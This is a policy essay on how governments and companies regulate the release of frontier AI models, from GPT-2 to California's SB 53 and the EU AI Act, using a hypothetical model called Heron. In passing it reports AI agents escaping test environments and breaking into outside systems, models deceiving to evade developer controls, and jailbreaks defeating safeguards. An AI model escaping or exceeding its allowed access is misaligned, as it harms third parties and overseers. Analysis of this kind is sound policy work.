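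The case for waiting weakened as other developers caught up. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI released the full model in November. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people had rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10 on average, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

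After nine months of releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The slow release may have helped, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had controlled all four parts of the release rule. In 2020 it replaced staged release with a commercial arrangement, keeping the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and selling access over the internet. This let it cut off abusive users but also gave it a financial reason to release.

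### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, which also cover subjects other than release, such as watermarks for AI-generated images and research on bias. Those on release were to test new models with internal and external red teams (people who try to make a system misbehave), guard unreleased weights against theft, and publish a report on each significant new model. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangers with governments and each other.

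Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. No one was assigned to decide what "more powerful overall" meant, and a specialized model that was better only at biology might not have been covered. The commitments set no consequence for a bad test result. If Heron had failed a cyber test, Larkfield could have reported the failure and still released the model without breaking its commitments.

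A company that broke a commitment faced no stated penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. The FTC would have had the best chance of proving a specific failure, such as a missing report, and a much harder time proving that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

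The White House presented the voluntary commitments as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). No federal regulation had replaced them when Biden left office, but company frameworks had taken over the part on testing and added the consequence that the commitments lacked.

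### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework in December. Both worked in four steps.

1. The company set capability thresholds. Anthropic's next threshold was a model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.
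2. It tested models as they grew. Anthropic promised to test each time effective computing power (computation adjusted for better algorithms) increased fourfold, and OpenAI each time it doubled.
3. If a model crossed a threshold, the company had to add safeguards. Anthropic's included stronger protection against theft of the weights and trials in which experts tried to get dangerous help out of the model.
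4. The company decided what to do. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a release until the required safeguards were ready.

Suppose Larkfield had adopted OpenAI's framework and Heron rated high for cybersecurity risk. Larkfield could train Heron to refuse requests for attacks, test it again, find that it now rated medium, and release it. The decision would then depend on how hard Larkfield's own employees or contractors had tried to get around the refusals. OpenAI's leadership made such decisions, and its board could reverse them. Neither developer needed an outsider's consent to release a model. Both have since rewritten their frameworks, and a California law later required large developers to publish one.

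### The Seoul commitments and the testing agreements

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt similar frameworks. Each agreed to publish its framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, to say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. As written, this went well beyond the White House commitments, because a test result could now block a release. But each company chose its own level, and several missed the deadline without any formal penalty. Later statutes in the European Union and some American states made parts of these promises binding.

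At this point no government had a right to see a model before its release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, obtained early access to models through NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to assess the models' capabilities and risks and, together with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. The two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model in November and an OpenAI model in December.

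The institute could not delay a release, whatever it found. NIST announced no penalty for a company that withheld a model or gave the testers too little time. The institute could complain, or it could stop cooperating and lose its access. These agreements remained the main federal arrangement for testing models before release until the government negotiated new ones in 2026.

### Executive Order 14110

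Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made some disclosure compulsory. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department.

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious risk to security, public health or safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its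 developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

Nobody can measure what a model will do before training it, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computation. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also applied to anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

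Commerce could change all these numbers after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order required it to update them regularly. Commerce could have covered the smaller version of Heron, at 9 × 10^25 operations, by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 without asking Congress.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to notify Commerce each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and to answer any questions within 30 days. If Larkfield planned to train Heron in August, it would have to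 notify Commerce by 15 April. After its last covered activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between zero and 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The estimate included zero because the rule's threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. Companies that did not comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Commerce also used its power to adjust the technical conditions, proposing to raise the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

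These measures did not form a complete rule on model releases. Commerce would have learned of Heron's 14 successful attacks from Larkfield's report, but section 4.2 gave the department no power to stop the release.

Even the reporting duty rested on a debatable use of the statute, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law. Commerce argued that the armed forces would depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable, whether hackers could disable them and whether enemies could turn them into weapons. The statute's broad wording on information supports this argument, but it is less clear that Congress meant a law on defence production to be used for general safety oversight of commercial software. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

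### What the revocation removed

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another (Federal Register, 2025), directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to grant all available exemptions if they could not do so immediately. Commerce had not yet finalized its reporting rule. A final rule would have remained in force until Commerce completed the procedure for rescinding it, although broad exemptions could have left it with little effect in the meantime.

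The revocation ended the federal government's regular source of information on training plans, the security of model weights, red-team results and the location of large computing clusters. Commerce was also no longer instructed to keep the reporting threshold up to date. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, and Trump's June 2026 order repeated some of the tasks in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service.

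The testing agreements, the company frameworks and the commitments made at the White House and in Seoul survived the order's revocation because none of them legally depended on it. The reporting duty, Biden's only compulsory measure, was therefore the first to end. The testing agreements also needed an agency willing to continue them. Trump's Commerce Department could have closed the AI Safety Institute but kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The agreements did not replace the reporting duty, since they covered only two companies that had volunteered, while the duty had applied to every American developer above the order's threshold.

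### California's SB 1047

While Commerce was preparing its rule, the California legislature passed a bill that would have let the state stop a release. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

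Before training began, the developer also had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

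The ban on release was a standard, but the bill used numbers to define which models it covered.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^26 operations, until Commerce changed it | 10^26 operations, until a state agency changed it from 2027 |
| Cost of training | No threshold | More than $100 million, adjusted only for inflation |
| Further training of a covered model | No separate threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027, and more than $10 million, adjusted only for inflation |
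| Biological models | 10^23 operations, adjustable | No separate threshold |
| Main duty | Report to Commerce | Prevent unreasonable risk, or do not release |

The Government Operations Agency would issue new computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, compared this power to the one Commerce held under Biden's order. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old threshold would remain in force. Unlike the statutory hammers of 1984, this default gave companies that liked the old threshold no reason to want the agency to hurry.

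The agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, and the bill covered only models that exceeded both. Suppose Heron cost $120 million to train and the bill covered it. If the price of computing power then halved, another developer could train an identical model for $60 million, and the bill would not cover it, whatever computing threshold the agency chose.

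Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He argued that regulation had to be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

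The objection about small models was sound, since the agency could never have regulated a cheap but dangerous one. The complaint about adaptability was weaker, because the bill required annual updates to the computing threshold. His point about use is harder to assess. Where a model is used matters a great deal if it is advising doctors, but much less if the worry is that someone will use it to design a weapon, which is the kind of harm the bill addressed.

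Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The day he vetoed the bill, he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quoted a policy specialist who expected other states to copy the vetoed bill or try something similar. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. A California State Assembly analysis lists independent audits among the provisions that SB 53's sponsors dropped to address opponents' concerns.

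### Did executive action delay legislation?

Congress passed no statute on frontier models between July 2023 and January 2025. The commitments and the order may have made a law seem unnecessary, but a divided Congress that seldom passes technology laws might not have passed one anyway. The executive may even have acted because Congress had not, which is how Hinckley Allen's lawyers presented the reporting rule.

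The White House asked for legislation, so there is little sign that it meant the companies' voluntary commitments to prevent it. The commitments could still have weakened the case for a law, because in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model voluntary action makes a law less worthwhile whatever the motive behind it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still proposed a licensing system for advanced models in September 2023, two months after the companies made the commitments. The proposal did not become law, and no public evidence links its failure to the commitments.

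California offers more direct evidence, because Governor Newsom pointed to executive work when he explained his veto. In his veto message he cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, and risk studies under his own executive order of September 2023, as examples of the scientific approach he wanted. He might still have vetoed the bill without that work. He also objected to its thresholds, the technology industry had lobbied hard against it, and he wrote that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

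It is much easier to show that executive action shaped legislation. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order. The bill required the state agency to consider federal thresholds when updating its own, and to keep its audit rules consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

The revocation is a rough test of the theory that Biden's order delayed legislation. If the order had been holding Congress back, revoking it should have made a statute more likely, yet Congress passed none in 2025. But the election that led to the revocation also gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress, and many of them wanted less regulation of AI, so demand for a federal law may have fallen at the same time.

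## 2024 to 2026: the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

Biden's order and California's vetoed bill both named a computing threshold and let an executive agency change it. Other governments have divided authority between the legislature and the executive differently. The European Union put the threshold in a statute and gave its legislature a veto over changes. South Korea's parliament left the threshold to the president. The United Kingdom tests models before release without a statute. China's regulators wrote their own filing rules.

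### The European Union: a number in the statute

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024 after more than three years of negotiation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

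Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Heron's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is twelve times the threshold. The European rule also covers the smaller version, which at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen below the thresholds in Biden's order and the California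 bill.

The Commission must amend the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which lets the EU's executive change details of a statute. Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new number and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block the change within three months and can extend that period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the number.

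This procedure resembles the legislative veto that Congress lost in 1983. It favours the Commission because a change takes effect if the legislators do nothing, and an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, although many more models exceeded it than when the Act was new.

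Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that small models can be dangerous too. Article 52 addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate individual models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex lists the criteria, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If Larkfield trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that could break into networks unaided, the Commission could therefore bring it under the stricter duties. Larkfield would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and would need new reasons. The power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it on a model that only designs proteins, even if those proteins were dangerous.

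### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for these models in a few paragraphs. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and others, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission organized the process and later endorsed the Code, but Parliament and the Council never voted on it.

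Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

The safety chapter builds on the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. A signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, promises not to release a model that exceeds that level, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, normally before release. Larkfield could choose the 5% limit in Heron's cyber test itself, as it could have under the Seoul commitments, but an official with legal powers can now question that choice.

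The Code may already be changing how officials read the AI Act. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act's article on these duties requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it, whereas the Code requires outside testing with some exceptions. If the AI Office holds every developer to the Code, companies that declined to sign it may have to follow much of it anyway.

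### Heron in Europe, from notification to restriction

Suppose Larkfield's board approves Heron's training run on 1 March 2027, and Larkfield knows that day that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, so its deadline is 15 March, which may be before training begins. Heron will cross the threshold after about 3.3 trillion of its 40 trillion tokens, or 8% of the way through training. The deadline is this early because developers have to reserve computing power well ahead, according to Recital 112 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

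Larkfield can argue in its notification that Heron is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission would probably reject the argument because Heron has broken 14 of 200 programs.

Larkfield then tests Heron, adds safeguards, submits its report and, without needing permission, releases the model in September. If the AI Office had doubts, it would normally start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange that the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the first tool of choice. A company that has built a product on Heron could also prompt scrutiny by filing a formal complaint through a channel the European Commission opened in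 July 2026.

If the dialogue fails, the AI Office can send a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

The Commission did not settle how these evaluations work until July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand the model weights, the source code and as much access as Larkfield's own employees have. It can also order Larkfield to stop logging what the testers do, which would make it harder for the company to learn the test and train Heron to pass it. The testing agreements of 2024 gave the US government no comparable powers.

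Suppose the Commission's experts get Heron to break 40 of the 200 programs. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask Larkfield to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article requires only that this stronger request be necessary and appropriate. Larkfield could instead offer to limit Heron's cyber functions to vetted customers, and the Commission could make that promise binding.

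If Larkfield refuses, the Commission can open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. It can then fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum is €60 million on a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Larkfield could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

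These steps could take many months while Heron stays on sale. The July regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must see a serious risk to health, safety or the public interest and find at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

This is the European power closest to the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, and it has a similar weakness. Article 93 provides for requests, whereas the power to order a model kept off the market appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted itself. A committee of member-state representatives gave an opinion on those rules, but Parliament and the Council could not veto them as they can veto a new threshold. A developer that received such an order would probably argue in court that the Commission had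 given itself more power than the legislature granted it.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

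Two incidents that summer made the security requests more urgent. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

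In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Office had just sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

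In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

A case might depend on whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that the two incidents are therefore exempt. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as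 a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Under the official's reading, the AI Office would have jurisdiction over an escape only after it happened, so a developer with poor containment would be outside the Act until a model escaped. The route that Bloomberg describes would let officials act earlier, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. Duties that depend on a model being put on the market were always likely to be hard to apply to damage it does before it is sold.

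### The Digital Omnibus and the speed of amendment

The EU has already amended the AI Act once. Most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone these duties. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed on 8 July. The changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

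The amendment took a little over eight months, which is fast for an EU statute and much faster than the Act itself. But most of the parties wanted a delay, and the approaching deadline put pressure on the rest. An amendment imposing new duties on developers would have faced more opposition, with no such deadline to speed it up. Congress similarly postponed its car-emission limits in the 1970s. The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission can still change by delegated act faster than an amendment could.

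### South Korea: a duty in the statute, a number in the decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems trained with a large amount of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article leaves the computation threshold to a presidential decree.

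The decree covers systems that reach 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Heron meets the compute threshold, but officials would have to judge the other two conditions. The smaller version falls below the threshold, so it is exempt regardless of its capabilities. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all three conditions, so the duty initially applied to no one.

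The president can change the number without the National Assembly's approval. The ministry published its draft decree in November 2025 and took comments for 40 days. Government lawyers then reviewed the text, and the cabinet approved it. The National Assembly can tell the government that a decree departs from the statute, but it can cancel the decree only by passing a new law.

The minister can order a developer to stop or correct a violation, and the statute caps the fine for disobeying at 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027. A president who wanted stricter oversight could therefore bring dozens of developers under the law by decree but could not threaten any of them with a large fine.

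The arrangement resembles Biden's order but is harder to undo. A new Korean president could raise the threshold until the duty applied to nobody, but the duty would remain in law, and the next president could revive it by lowering the threshold.

### The United Kingdom: testing without a statute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal power to demand access to a model, no threshold for choosing which models it tests and no authority to delay a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and the government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding.

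The UK AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. The UK institute's staff tried published and privately developed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and found that these routinely defeated the version of the safeguards they tested. The institutes published their report only after the release. The decision to release the model was Anthropic's, and the company broke no rule. The finding was not unusual, since jailbreaks also worked on other companies' models.

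Voluntary access has advantages. A developer may show more to a technical partner than to a regulator that can fine it, and the institute has been able to recruit specialists and change its tests without waiting for legislation. But the public cannot easily tell how often a developer has refused access or allowed too little time for testing.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body. The government kept postponing the bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier bill.

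A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its proposal is much wider than Labour's earlier one because it covers AI's effects on people's rights in general, not only the release of a few powerful models. The committee cannot make the government introduce a bill.

The institute may have made it easier for ministers to delay legislation, since they can point to tests already taking place. A wish to avoid a dispute with Washington or a lack of parliamentary time would also explain the delay.

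### China: approval under administrative measures

China comes closest of the four to requiring permission before release, though it has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their services can influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category that in practice includes most public chatbots.

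In practice, a company making a "filing" waits for approval before offering its service to the public. It submits its documents and test results to the provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

The tests have numerical thresholds, set out in a technical document of February 2024 that became a national standard in 2025. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 900 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

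Most of these tests concern what a model says, including on forbidden political subjects, discrimination and personal data. Heron might fail because of its answers on politics, then pass after retraining while still being able to break into programs. The measures have no computing threshold and do not apply to research or internal use that offers no service to the public in mainland China. A small chatbot can therefore need approval while a much more capable model used only inside a laboratory does not.

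Chinese regulators can rewrite these rules quickly. They published a draft in April 2023, took comments for a month, softened several provisions and had the measures in force by 15 August. Companies had some influence over the draft but have little afterwards, because courts there do not hear direct challenges to ministerial rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, can amend or annul these rules.

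China's State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the national legislature in 2023 and 2024, then left it out of its plan for 2025. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no threshold or test for releasing a model, so regulators still set the rules that apply in practice.

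### Who controls the threshold

| | Who sets the threshold | Who can change it | How fast | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Parliament and the Council: 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act; Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act | Usually three to six months once the Commission adopts the act; the 2026 amending law took eight months | Parliament or the Council can block the change; a developer can contest its own model's classification |
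| South Korea | The president, by decree: 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions | The president, with the cabinet | Months, including 40 days for comments on the 2025 draft | The public can comment; the National Assembly can protest, or pass a new law |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the institute and the developer agree on what to test | The institute and the developer | At once | The developer can refuse; Parliament can press ministers or legislate |
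| China | The CAC and other regulators: public influence, with no computing threshold | The same regulators | About four months for the 2023 measures | The public can comment on drafts; the State Council can annul the rules |

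## 2025 to 2026: company safety frameworks become state law

Unlike any of these governments, California, New York and Illinois specify by statute which developers must have a safety framework and let those developers decide most of what it contains. Companies began publishing such frameworks in 2023, when no American legislature required them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Exactly a year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the new act as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

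The act's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers have made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of these developers report consistently or fully enough. The voluntary frameworks therefore did not prevent a statute, but they gave legislators a starting point. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups, and no AI companies, as the bill's sponsors.

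The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later training. The smaller version of Heron, at 9 × 10^25, falls below that threshold. If Larkfield used another 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the act would apply.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million and a model three times the size of Heron would not need a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model at release, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face none for ignoring these duties.

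A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of models used only inside the company. The statute requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It does not set a limit on risk, prescribe a test or give any official the power to stop a release.

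It does define the catastrophic risks the framework must address. Each involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used Heron to attack a power grid and supervised each step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

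Suppose Larkfield's framework forbids the release of any model that breaks more than 5% of its 200 test programs, and Larkfield's model Heron breaks 7%. Releasing Heron would violate the framework and therefore the act. Larkfield could instead raise the limit to 8%. The act allows this as long as Larkfield publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and its text doesn't require the justification to be a good one. California's lawyers might still argue that the old limit applied until the new one was public.

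A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it releases a model. It can wait until the day of release, which leaves the public no time to object beforehand. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why.

### Incidents, penalties and definitions

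Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts even without injury if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

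These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The act gives employees who work on these risks some protection if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. This may be one of the more useful provisions, because outsiders will seldom know whether a company ran the tests it promised.

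Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That cap equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The European maximum of 3% is fifteen times as high, though a Californian company could be penalized for several violations.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its computing threshold, whereas SB 53 only lets one recommend changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider federal and international thresholds, and whether a developer could tell before training a model that it would be covered. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

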